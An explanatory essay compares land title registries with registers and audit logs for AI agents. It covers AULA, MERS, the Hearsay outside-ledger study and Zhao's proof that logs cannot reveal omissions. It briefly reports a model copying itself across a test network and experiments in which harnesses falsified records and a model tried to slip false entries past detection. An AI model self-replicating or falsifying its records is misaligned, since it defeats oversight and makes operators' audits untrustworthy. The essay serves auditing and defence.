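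A national registry would record each A-corp's existence, its owners and the public keys of the agents that may act for it. The other party to a transaction would check the signature on an agent's credential against those keys, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect a check to take roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. The registry could also publish the limits of each agent's authority. For example, an agent might be authorized to commit the A-corp to up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date, and a transaction beyond those limits would fail the check.

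This would remove a difficulty in company law, where an outsider often cannot see what a board told its representative in private. But a seller who can look up an agent's limit also learns how far to push the price. AULA hides the limit from the public, but the credential in its sample exchange shows it to the other party.

| | English land register | AULA's register | A-corp registry |
|---|---|---|---|
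| What an entry covers | Ownership of land and many of the rights over it | Identity and legal status of an agent or dataset | An AI-run company, its owners and its keys |
| Name behind the entry | Open to the public | Held by the registrar | On file, but need not be shown to the other party |
| Limits of authority | Restrictions on a sale appear on the register | Only a seal appears | Could appear in full |
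| Legal effect | Section 58 | Needs legislation | Needs legislation |

On 4 November 2026 the Singaporean MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a similar registry, through which different parties could verify an agent's identity and mandate. CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026) reports Tin's argument that agents now act on people's behalf and so need to be identifiable and accountable. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aims but said only that the government would assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

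Several smaller projects are already under way in Singapore. One regulator is working with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies to see whether the Domain Name System, which matches website names to network addresses, could also identify agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a financial transaction and keep records for auditors. The government's technology agency is building an internal register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them. This register is the least ambitious of the three and probably the easiest to make complete, since the government can order its own agencies to use it.

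The EU's AI Act already provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. Blycha and colleagues point out that an entry identifies a system and its provider but does not limit what the system does.

### How much evidence supports AULA

Nobody yet knows how well AULA works, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. A simulation now running on a supercomputer compares the harm agents cause under AULA and under ordinary controls. The researchers plan to publish the results separately.

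They also say their claims to prevent certain failures "by construction" are design claims, which still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. That analysis would have to cover an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records, two companies that collude, and a dishonest control-plane operator. They have not yet reported how much delay the checks add.

The closest evidence they cite comes from Flinders University, where Kereopa-Yorke and Praino placed a layer of fixed rules between users and four leading AI models. Every model improved across about 12,600 scored responses, which suggests that software outside a model can make its behaviour more reliable. But the researchers limited their recommendations to single answers in public-sector advice and excluded agents, so the result does little to support a register of agents' authority.

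Most of AULA's authors work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the architecture and currently maintains its open protocols. A footnote in the paper invites governments and companies to hold confidential commercial discussions. A government that adopted AULA could replace the registry software later, but it would still depend on whoever maintained the protocols to certify the replacement. A government would be wise to wait for results from someone with no stake in the design.

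### Cook County's optional register

Land offers a better test of whether people value a register like this. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Torrens Title*, the Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed Cook County's property records, and the Illinois legislature responded with a Torrens law in 1897. To register, an owner had to establish ownership in court, and the state then guaranteed the title. The county ran registration and recording side by side, and owners could choose between them, until Illinois repealed the Torrens system in 1996.

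Four economists used this choice to study the value of each system. Miceli, Munneke and colleagues (2002), in *Title Systems and Land Values*, built a model in which registration raises land values, other things being equal. They warned that a simple price comparison would mislead because owners had chosen their own system. Miceli, Munneke and colleagues (2008), in *A Question of Title*, applied the idea to commercial and industrial buildings.

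In the 2008 model, a rival claimant appears with probability θ and has a valid claim. Under recording, the claimant takes the land and pays the owner for the buildings. Under registration, the owner keeps everything and a public fund pays the claimant for the land. Owners in both systems pay a fair price for insurance against these losses. If transfers cost the same in both systems, the difference in the property's value is

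V(reg) − V(rec) = θ²(R − I − T) / (1 + θ)

Here R is the present value of the property's returns, I is the value of the buildings, and T is the expected cost of future transfers. The difference, R − I − T, is roughly what the land would be worth with no risk to its title.

The result is always positive, but because the risk is squared, it is tiny when the risk is low. If the land would be worth $1 million, registration adds about $9,100 at a 10% risk and only $99 at a 1% risk. At the lower risk, registration isn't worthwhile if it adds more than that to the total cost of future transfers. In Cook County it probably added much more, because understaffing and bureaucracy made registered transfers considerably more expensive. The model therefore predicts that only owners with doubtful titles would register.

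Miceli and colleagues tested this on 2,363 sales from 1986–87 and 1990–91. Only 206 of the properties, or 8.7%, were in the registration system. After adjusting for owners' choice of whether to register, they estimated that registration raised the price of commercial property and lowered the price of industrial property. Both estimates were statistically significant but implausibly large. Taken literally, they mean that registration multiplied commercial prices by about eight and cut industrial prices by about 90%. The industrial estimate also rests on only 65 registered sales.

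The study's broader conclusion, that properties were divided between the systems roughly as the model predicts, is more plausible. But the study had no direct measure of title risk and inferred it from facts such as the building's age and the number of registered properties nearby. A cluster of registered properties might reflect the habits of local lawyers rather than title risk.

The economists were puzzled to find that commercial properties in the recording system would apparently have sold for more under registration. Owners may have stayed in the recording system partly because they had to pay for the court proceeding at the start and might not own the property long enough to benefit.

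Cook County was one of several American places to give up title registration. Hamilton County, Ohio, no longer issues new certificates of registered title, according to the Hamilton County Recorder's Office's *Registered Land*, and Colorado's scheme ended similarly. These cases suggest that a legal guarantee won't attract many users if joining is expensive and the office is slow. An agent register that took a week to approve each new sub-agent would have the same trouble attracting users. The American cases don't show that registration fails when everyone has to use it, however. England made registration compulsory on sale throughout the country in 1990.

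### Agents that never register

In Cook County, owners with doubtful titles had the most to gain from registering, because registration protected them against rival claims. An operator planning a fraud, by contrast, would probably avoid registering its AI agent, because registration ties the agent to someone whom victims can sue.

Arbel and colleagues argue that a voluntary register would not be enough. A business can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to refuse. Some agents will present false credentials. Some buyers and sellers want anonymity because their deal is illegal, and others would rather not check credentials, since checking costs money and ignorance may protect them from blame.

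Their remedy would require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and businesses to verify those agents. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, health care and driving.

AULA could start smaller, because a single company can refuse unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on how many agents register, and that the ordinary courts would still handle harm to people outside any contract. Refusal also has no effect on an agent that takes what it needs without dealing with anyone. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model copied itself onto all eight machines in a test network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Such a copy would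 not be in any register, and AULA could stop it only when it tried to buy something, get paid, or use the data of a company that checks.

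## The case for a record written by someone other than the operator

In AULA and most of the log formats described above, the operator's own software writes the first version of each entry. Supporters of a third approach object that sealing or registering an entry afterwards can't make it true. They care most about who wrote it, and would rather have a plain list from an outsider than a signed and chained one from the party whose conduct is in dispute.

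Land registries routinely work this way. When Ann sells her house to Cara, both sign the transfer, but neither can write in the register. In England, the registrar makes the entry. Even a California recorder, who doesn't judge whether a deed is valid, stamps it with its time of arrival, so Cara can't later falsely claim she filed before a rival buyer.

### MERS

American mortgage lenders built a registry on the opposite principle. They had begun to bundle mortgages and sell them to investors, so a single loan might be sold several times, and recording each transfer at a county office took time and money. According to ProPublica's *A Closer Look at MERS*, banks helped create the Mortgage Electronic Registration System, or MERS, in 1997 as a private alternative. The lender named MERS in the county's records as its stand-in, and later sales of the loan appeared only in the MERS database. By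 2011 the database covered about 31 million active loans and MERS had about 5,000 members, according to the *Consent Order* (2011) issued jointly by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, and four other agencies.

MERS members reported their own transfers. Christopher Peterson, a law professor who has written several papers on MERS, told ProPublica that the database held no signatures or copies of documents, and that a member could enter information "if it feels like it".

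Members' employees also signed on behalf of MERS, which appointed them as "certifying officers" who could transfer a mortgage from MERS to the bank that wanted to foreclose. One Chase employee testified that she was a vice president and assistant secretary of MERS. She had never spoken to anyone there and did not know where its headquarters were. If she signed a document as a MERS officer for her own bank, it would name two organisations even though the bank's staff had produced all of it.

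Alan White, another law professor, compared MERS's ownership records with public ones and found that fewer than 30% of the mortgages had an accurate record in MERS. A mismatch doesn't prove which record is wrong, but Fannie Mae, one of the companies behind MERS, said it would "never rely on" the database to find a loan's owner. *Losing the Paper* (White, 2012) later described a widening gap between the legal rules for transferring mortgages and what lenders did. MERS maintained that its system made title information more reliable. Its chief executive, Arnold (2010), told a congressional subcommittee that borrowers could use it to find the company servicing their loan and, "in many cases", the owner.

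In 2011 the regulators found that MERS had failed to supervise its services properly or maintain adequate internal controls, which MERS neither admitted nor denied. They ordered it to plan for "system-to-system reconciliations", which compare its data with its members' own systems, and to require a yearly independent report from the members that the regulators supervised. The regulators ended the order in January 2018 because MERS had fully complied, according to the OCC's *Order Terminating the April 13, 2011 Consent Order* (2018). They never challenged the practice of letting bank employees sign as MERS officers, as American Banker's *Regulatory Order Really a Win for Embattled MERS* pointed out.

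MERS also did well in court. HousingWire's *The Battle Over MERS* counted more than 400 rulings, and MERS claimed to have won at least 386 of them. In two notable defeats, a federal bankruptcy judge in New York decided that MERS had no standing to transfer mortgages for the banks, and an Oregon appeals court held in 2012 that a lender using MERS could not foreclose without going to court. But these disputes were mostly about whether MERS had the legal power to act, which a court could uphold without checking the database. Mondaq's *The Myths and Merits of MERS*, which defends the company, reports that courts have consistently barred borrowers from challenging the signing officers' transfers because the borrowers were not parties to them. Those courts did not need to decide whether the transfers were accurate.

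Levitin (2013) argues in *The Paper Chase* that MERS and related legal changes made it cheaper to sell mortgages but harder to tell who owned them. The unclear ownership became a problem after the initial savings, when lenders had to prove their rights in a wave of foreclosures.

A hash chain would have made changes to MERS's database detectable, but it would not have added the sales that members never reported. Still, MERS is an imperfect test of who should write a record, because county recorders also depend on lenders to bring in their paperwork. Incentives may explain part of the difference. A buyer who fails to record a deed risks losing the land to someone who does, while a MERS member seems to have risked much less by leaving an entry out of date.

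### What an auditor needs from an agent's record

Agent logs resemble MERS in that the party with the most to explain usually supplies the entries. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

and attach a condition to each part. For the £40,000 payment, the conditions might look like this:

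| Part | Auditor's question | What the record would need |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | Payee, account number and amount |
| c, the context | In what circumstances? | Earlier attempts, refusals and approvals |
| ν, compliance | Did it follow the policy? | Every field the policy depends on |
| r, responsibility | Who was responsible? | The chain from finance manager to agent to payment tool |
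| σ, integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Protection against later changes |

The context matters because a payment that looks normal may be the second attempt at one that the firm's software had blocked. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that the record always omits, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. A log that uses OpenTelemetry's defaults leaves out the amount of each payment, so an auditor could read a million entries without learning whether the agent had kept to its £50,000 limit.

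Nian and colleagues grade integrity on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 allows only additions, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures. This is a sensible scale for protection against later editing, but even a level 3 record can have been false when it was written.

Their measure of completeness runs into the same difficulty. It is a fraction:

action coverage = relevant actions in the record / relevant actions taken

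An auditor can count the numerator from the log but needs another source for the denominator. If only the harness writes records, there may be no such source.

### What readers can tell from the harness's own record

*Hearsay* (Dai et al., September 2026) is the most thorough test of this problem so far. It first examined 16 agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 had nothing similar.

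An AI model read each framework's source code three times and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed. Human reviewers did not check this question, and the survey left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues had five harnesses run fourteen programming tasks, each for at most seven minutes. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark. The researchers then gave the records to three AI models and asked what had gone wrong in each run. The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

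The readers were much worse at judging how far to trust a record. They had to quote the passages that supported their answers and label each as the agent's own words or as firmer evidence, such as a tool's output. All three overestimated the share of firmer evidence, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points.

The researchers also altered 115 records in one place each, by removing, changing or inventing a passage. They refined the alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. Then they showed readers one copy at a time:

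| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, but it also flagged many of the clean ones. Claude was slightly better at telling altered records from clean ones, but it missed half of the alterations.

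Missing material was especially hard to spot. Aider's own hash chain verified on all 28 of the study's falsified aider runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply. Claude flagged 7 of those 14 records as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it flagged honest records more often. Claude did far better with invented sentences, flagging all 14 records that contained one. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, the same rate as for honest records.

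### An outside ledger

Dai and colleagues' solution is to have a party outside the harness keep its own record of the same events. Whatever a harness writes in its log, it still has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the researchers placed a recorder at both points. One part copied every message between the harness and the model, and the other noted each program that started and each file that changed. The harness could not write to this record, and in the last main set of runs it could reach the outside world only through the recorder.

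An auditor compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Anything only in the ledger is an omission from the record, and anything only in the record is an invention or an alteration. The researchers call the search for inventions and alterations the reverse check. The comparison is mechanical and doesn't depend on a reader's judgement. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting the file into pieces, plus a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

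| Test | False records found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing falsely during its runs | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| First model's runs, on which the researchers wrote the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Second model's runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Third model's runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

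The fourth row is the best evidence because the researchers had committed to every rule before the records existed. The third row shows only one false alarm, but the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the check would have flagged 37 clean records.

To test whether the rules were too loose to flag anything, the researchers compared clean records with the ledgers of different runs, and the check flagged all 199 mismatched pairs. It raised no false alarms in 140 records, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and the runs repeated the same fourteen tasks. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 runs a month could have about 200 false alarms to investigate.

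The omission check correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records. These came from SWE-agent, which had dropped tool calls without any tampering. The researchers discovered that fault only because they had a second record to compare. This may be the strongest practical argument for a second writer, since most firms are more likely to have a buggy harness than one designed to falsify records.

When an AI model tried to add false entries that would escape detection, it found one gap, which the researchers then closed.

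A harness can also deceive the model itself, in which case the ledger's message log contains the false information. The researchers built a harness that reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The other half of the ledger recorded each test program's exit code, which exposed the false reports in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The ledger cannot verify the instructions that the harness writes to the model. It also cannot fully verify the last tool output of a run. That output never goes back to the model, so if the harness alters it, the ledger's only check on it is the program's exit code. If the purchasing agent's final act were to pay the £40,000 invoice, the exit code would show that the payment program finished normally, but not how much it paid.

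A more basic limit is that the operator ran the ledger. The ledger was independent of the harness, but Dai and colleagues had to assume that the operator was honest. They partly tested this assumption by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the third model's runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An outsider who suspects the operator would do better to ask for the provider's copies, because the operator can't rewrite them.

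### Why a verified log can still be incomplete

Experiments leave open whether a stronger seal or a cleverer reader might succeed where these failed. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves, using almost no mathematics, that neither can do so for omissions.

Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, starts from claims firms make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that claim until the firm specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In Zhao's invented example, the specified claim is that a person approved every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The possible verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable".

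Now imagine two versions of March. In the first, the agent sends three such emails, all approved. In the second, it sends the same three and a fourth that nobody approved, and the log omits the fourth. If L₁ and L₂ are the two logs, then L₁ = L₂, and any rule f that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases:

f(L₁) = f(L₂)

"Undecidable" is the only verdict that is safe in both versions, because "supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

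Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the software computes them from the entries, which are identical in both logs. A checkpoint held by an outsider doesn't help either. The witnesses in *The Agent Record* can catch a registry that removes an entry after a checkpoint, but they can't detect an email that never entered the log. A better reader couldn't tell the two logs apart either.

The missing evidence is what Zhao calls coverage, which rules out an unrecorded violation. In the example, it comes from the firm's mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email must pass through. The agent's signed and chained log passes verification but lists three emails, while the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account.

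The gateway's record reveals the gap but not its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore keeps the verdict on that email as "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it, and advises the firm to have the gateway record which program sends each message.

The claim that an agent sent no email without approval is much easier to disprove than to support. One email that the agent certainly sent disproves it, provided the log of approvals is complete and contains no approval for that exact email. Supporting the claim requires a record that would have revealed any violation, so all of the agent's email must pass through a gateway that it can't bypass. If the agent can also log in to a webmail account, the gateway's list of emails may be incomplete.

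The proof assumes that the outside writer is accurate and that the operator omits actions but never invents them. The aider runs show that the second assumption is too generous, but relaxing it would only make the operator's log less informative. The first assumption is a more serious weakness because a faulty gateway would undermine the whole comparison. Zhao has not tried the method on a working agent.

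Financial auditors have long worked this way, tracing transactions from outside sources into a company's books to see whether any are missing. Zhao wants standards bodies to make it routine for agents: each operator would name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and regularly compare the two records. The purchasing firm would have several candidates:

| Second writer | What it can record | What it would miss |
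|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Messages to and from the model | What the tools did afterwards |
| Monitor on the agent's machine | Programs started and files changed | The content of a program's output |
| Mail gateway | Emails that pass through it | Emails sent another way |
| Authorisation server | Permissions and approvals | Whether the agent kept to them |
| Bank | Payments from the firm's accounts | Why the agent made them |

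The bank is the obvious choice for recording payments, because it already does so and the agent can't move money out of the account without it. Many other actions, such as deleting a file or reading a customer's details, don't normally involve an outside party, so someone would have to arrange for one to record them.

Without a second record, investigators have little else to rely on. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote what. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in ordinary conditions, but only 22% to 24% after the researchers removed every agent's name. They don't present the method as a substitute for good records.

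### Cost and privacy

Keeping two records takes more resources than keeping one, but the added technical overhead appears modest. In the third model's runs, the Hearsay ledger needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The researchers' own version took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

Delay seems manageable as well. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the operator's policies and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, less than 1% of even a one-second wait for a model's reply. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it wrongly stopped or held up 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 invoices would have to release about 120 payments by hand. A second writer that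 only records would avoid this problem. The researchers tested their own tool, and they acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case.

Maintaining the comparison is probably the larger expense. Somebody has to write a rule for each log format, update it when the software changes, and investigate the mismatches. Firms may try to avoid this work, and MERS is a warning here because its founders set out to save time and fees, and unclear records caused problems later.

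Privacy is a harder objection. A ledger that copies every message between a harness and a model will contain whatever the agent read, including customers' details and confidential contracts. Keeping a second copy gives thieves another target and may conflict with data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, restricted access and storing digests in place of content, but they admit they have not shown which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

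Zhao proposes keeping only the fields that the verdict depends on. To check the claim about emails, the gateway needs the sender, the recipient, the time and a digest of the attachment, but not the text. The regulators similarly ordered MERS to stop collecting data that had no reasonable connection to its operations.

This works well for questions the firm anticipated, but an investigator with an unexpected question may find that the field they need was never recorded. Digests also make the comparison more brittle, since both writers have to format each message identically. The compromise loses little for payments, because a bank statement already contains not much more than the amount, date and payee. A firm whose agent handles medical letters might reasonably accept a weaker audit in return for keeping fewer copies.

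### Collusion between the writers

Two records are better than one only if the same person can't falsify both. In Zhao's example, the agent's team, the identity team and the IT department each supply a log, but they all work for the same firm. Separate logs protect the firm's managers from a careless or dishonest team, but give much less protection to a supplier who suspects the managers, because the managers could order all three teams to change their logs. The MERS signing officers show that acting under a separate name adds little protection when the same employees do the work.

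Collusion is a weaker objection where the main worry is error. Suppose the harness fails to record one payment in 100 and the bank's feed fails to report one in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, only one payment in 100,000 will be missing from both records. That share rises if both depend on the same faulty software, so it makes sense to choose a second writer with different systems as well as different staff.

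The best second writer for guarding against deliberate fraud is one that the operator doesn't pay or control and that has something to lose by lying. A model provider only partly fits, because the operator is its customer. The supplier who received the £40,000 also has a record, but a sham supplier would be part of the fraud. A bank is more promising, since its accounts have to balance and a false statement could cost it far more than one customer's business. Collusion would still be possible, but a finance manager who wants to hide a payment would have to corrupt someone at the bank as well as edit the firm's log.

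## The case that land is a poor model for agent logs

Legislatures designed recording offices and title registers for land, and a sceptic may doubt that software designers can learn much from them. Ann's house stays where it is, there is only one of it, and the courts of one country can decide who owns it. The purchasing agent can run as ten copies on servers in several countries, and its log consists mostly of things a land registry would never record.

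### Copies and borders

Suppose the firm starts ten copies of its agent to clear a backlog of invoices. All ten use the same credentials, and one pays the wrong supplier. The log shows that the agent made the payment but not which copy did, so an investigator can't tell what that copy had read beforehand. Surveyors, by contrast, can tell two identical houses apart because the houses stand on different plots.

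The obvious fix is to give every copy its own identifier and record which agent it came from, much as land registries do when an owner divides a plot. But copying an agent differs from dividing land because it takes nothing from the original. If Ann sells half her garden, she has only half left, whereas every copy of an agent could receive the full £50,000 limit.

A firm could make a grant behave more like land by setting a total and dividing it. If the total is B and the copies receive b₁, b₂ and so on, the system that issues grants would enforce

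b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

An agent with £50,000 for the week could pass £30,000 to one copy and £20,000 to another, leaving nothing for a third. Permission to read customers' files can't be split up this way, because any number of copies can use it in full.

Land is also not completely fixed. Galloway, Cantatore and Parsons mention in *Mapping the Bounds for Integration of Blockchain Titles in a Torrens System* that Australia's tectonic plate moves about 7 centimetres a year, so Queensland has had to adjust its survey coordinates. A plot keeps its identity because officials give it a unique identifier and maintain the map behind it. Maintaining an agent's identity would take more work, since a firm might change the agent's model, instructions and tools in the same month.

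Borders are a more serious difficulty. A British firm might run an American company's model on a server in Ireland and buy steel from a German supplier, and no country's registrar would have an obvious claim to the record. An official register of agents would therefore need a treaty, or several national registers that recognised each other's entries. Borders cause fewer problems for a plain log, because a hash chain can be verified in the same way everywhere, even if courts differ in how much weight they give it. A log that names the operator also gives a court someone to pursue, because the operator has an address.

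### Recording conduct

The sceptic can also point to volume. HM Land Registry holds more than 27 million titles for England and Wales, according to BTW Media, an outlet that covers internet infrastructure. A single agent logging one event per second would produce that many entries in just over ten months.

A land register mainly records who holds rights in land, whereas an agent log records actions. The register shows that Ann owns the house, but not that she repainted the kitchen. Because land registries have little experience of recording what people do with their rights, a company's account books or an aircraft's flight recorder may be a better model for agent logs.

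This objection defeats any plan to run the whole log like a title register. It is much weaker against a register of grants, which confer rights and change rarely. Some acts are also like deeds, because they change what people owe each other. Reading a web page changes nobody's rights, but when the agent orders £40,000 of steel, the firm takes on a debt, and the order's date and terms matter as a deed's do.

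Privacy is another reason to treat grants and acts differently. A land register is public because the next buyer may be a stranger. A public log of the agent's acts would show competitors what the firm pays for steel and which suppliers it has dropped. Publishing only digests would not hide an entry that contains little more than a payee and a round sum, because a competitor could hash every plausible combination until one matched. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents that attack, but the number and timing of the entries would still show how busy the firm is. AULA avoids most of these problems by publishing an agent's status and keeping its acts private.

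### Statute and public money

Section 58 of the Land Registration Act 2002 gives a registered English title its force, and the state pays for mistakes in the register. In 2024–25 HM Land Registry allocated £6 million to about 750 claims, BTW Media reports. The keeper of an agent log has no statute that gives its entries similar force and no public fund to cover its errors.

Arruñada (2018), in *Blockchain's Struggle to Deliver Impersonal Exchange*, argues that without public intervention, a blockchain can at most support trade in claims *in personam*, which are enforceable against a particular person. Ownership of land is a right *in rem*, enforceable against everyone, including people who never dealt with the owner.

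Indefeasibility therefore doesn't carry over to a private log. But many disputes about agents will be between parties who already have a contract, and they may need only a claim against a particular person. The firm and its steel supplier could agree in advance that a log kept by an outside custodian settles what the agent ordered, and the custodian could promise to pay for its own mistakes up to a limit. That agreement would not bind outsiders, such as the firm's other creditors.

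### Internet address registries

Internet addresses are a useful parallel because, like agent logs, they are intangible and cross borders. Five regional registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses, and companies buy and sell blocks of the older IPv4 addresses. BTW Media asks how far these registries should copy land registries in a commentary that reports no new research. The commentary's case for letting holders move between registries relies on the Number Resource Society, an advocacy group.

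According to the commentary, the comparison with land first fails on location. A network can announce the same IP address block from several sites at once, and the registered holder, the company announcing it and the business using it may all be different. Land law gives weight to physical possession, but treating an announcement as possession could reward a hijacker. A registry's region is only an administrative division, so a block shouldn't be tied permanently to the region where it was first registered. BTW Media wants holders to be able to move a block and its history to another registry, and the same arrangement would suit a firm that changes its log provider.

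It also warns against treating a cryptographic certificate as a title deed. Holders of internet addresses can obtain certificates that let them authorise routes, but an internet standard forbids using these certificates to authenticate real-world documents or transactions. An employee with access to the certificate system may have no authority to sell the company's addresses. Similarly, an agent's credential does not prove that the agent has authority to make a transaction.

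The land model remains useful mostly for its practice of keeping a chain of title. ARIN, the IP address registry for North America, asks for documents covering every merger or sale between the original holder and the present one. BTW Media recommends that registries record exactly what they verified at each link in the chain, correct errors by adding an entry instead of overwriting one, and leave the rest of a block unaffected when one part is disputed. When a holder splits a block of 256 addresses into two of 128, both new records should point back to the old one.

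It would also keep compensation, but within narrower limits than land registries do. The registry would always pay to correct its own record. It would pay for a failed sale only if the loss was reasonably foreseeable, and for an interrupted service only if the claimant could prove the cause.

BTW Media does not discuss AI agents, and address blocks are easier to register because nobody can copy one. Its most useful advice for log designers is still to state what was checked. An entry for the £40,000 payment could record that the credential was valid at 10:02 and that nobody checked the finance manager's authority. A reader would then know how much to rely on the entry.

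### Szabo's replicated titles

The computer scientist Nick Szabo had already tried to cover land and internet addresses with one design. In *Secure Property Titles with Owner Authority* (1998), he worried about governments and thugs who forge or destroy public records, and about insiders who alter electronic ones. In *Using crypto to solve a part of the DNS/TM mess* (1999), he offered the same scheme for internet names and addresses.

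In Szabo's design, a group called a property club keeps copies of a public database on many servers. Each title lists the property and the owner's public key, includes the previous owner's signature, and comes with all the earlier titles. An owner can divide or merge plots by signing a message that retires the old descriptions and links them to the new ones.

The hard part is preventing an owner from selling the same house twice. Szabo borrowed a method in which each change goes to a group of servers large enough to overlap with any other such group. If up to f of the n servers may give false answers, the overlap must contain at least 2f + 1 servers, which requires n > 4f.

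With nine servers, two of which may lie, groups of seven are large enough, since any two groups share at least 7 + 7 − 9 = 5 servers. Ann sends her signed transfer to seven servers, and Cara checks with seven before she pays. If Ann then tries to sell to someone else, at least three honest servers in the second buyer's group will already know about Cara. (Szabo's summary has Ann contact only 2f + 1 servers, or five, which is too few because two groups of five might share just one.)

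Szabo admitted that the design falls short of the ideal. The servers can't forge an owner's signature, but a quarter of them acting together can block a sale. The owner's main remedy is for the honest servers to leave, start a new group with the old titles, and prove that the others broke the rules.

Szabo conceded a larger gap in a section called "Correspondence to Ground". Squatters may occupy and improve land that the database assigns to someone else, and most of the people who enforce property rights may approve. He suggested that titles could expire unless owners renewed them, or that squatters could set up a rival registry and show that it matched reality better. Recording more about the land itself would also help, but Szabo warned that it would make titles less secure and more expensive to audit.

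The gap is smaller when the record controls the thing it describes. Szabo thought that software alone could enforce rights to purely informational property, such as names. A grant can work the same way if the payment tool checks the register before every payment, because deleting the grant then stops the agent from paying. But a log of completed payments can differ from what happened, just as Szabo's database can differ from the land.

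### Honduras

Governments later tried parts of this idea on real registries. In May 2015 the Texas company Factom announced that Honduras would put its land titles on a blockchain. Factom's Peter Kirby told Reuters that bureaucrats had been able to get into the existing database and give themselves beachfront properties (*Honduras to build land title registry using bitcoin technology*, 2015). The Honduran government's chief of staff did not respond to Reuters.

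Factom's partner Epigraph designed software to protect each document during submission, review and recording. The registry would write a hash of the finished record to the blockchain, and a reader could later check a copy against that hash. Graglia and Mellon, researchers at the think tank New America, describe the project as an attempt. By December, SiliconANGLE's *Factom's Blockchain Land Registry Tool trial stalls* (2015) attributed the lack of progress to Honduran politics, and CoinDesk's *Blockchain Land Title Project 'Stalls' in Honduras* described the partnership itself as contested. The project produced no measurable results.

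If Kirby was right about the database, hashes would have exposed later edits to it but done little about the registry's other problems. Transparency International's *Honduras* describes a wealthy applicant who received title to 25,000 hectares in two hours, although the legal limit was 5,000 and ordinary people waited about six years. A blockchain would have preserved that title. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Bitcoin, Blockchain, and Land Reform* quotes a US government estimate that only 30% of legally held properties were registered. Honduras had spent roughly $100 million on earlier reforms, including a digital registry, but Graglia and Mellon report that by 2015 the data was obsolete for lack of upkeep and the property agency had gone back to paper.

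### Georgia

Georgia's project did go into operation. Starting in 2016, the blockchain company Bitfury added a timestamping layer to the national registry. The registry kept the documents on its own systems and published hashes on the Bitcoin blockchain, eventually covering 1.5 million land records, according to *Blockchain and Property Rights*. It continued to register land as before, and buyers and sellers still had to visit an office.

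Georgia cleaned up its land registry before adding a blockchain, though supporters often credit the blockchain. *Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (2022), published by the anti-corruption research centre U4, traces the improvement to reforms that began in 2004. Georgia rebuilt the agency, digitised its maps, simplified registration and replaced bribes for fast service with an official fee. The country's score on an international corruption index rose sharply after those reforms and levelled off after 2016. The index covers the whole public sector, so it is weak evidence of the blockchain's own effect.

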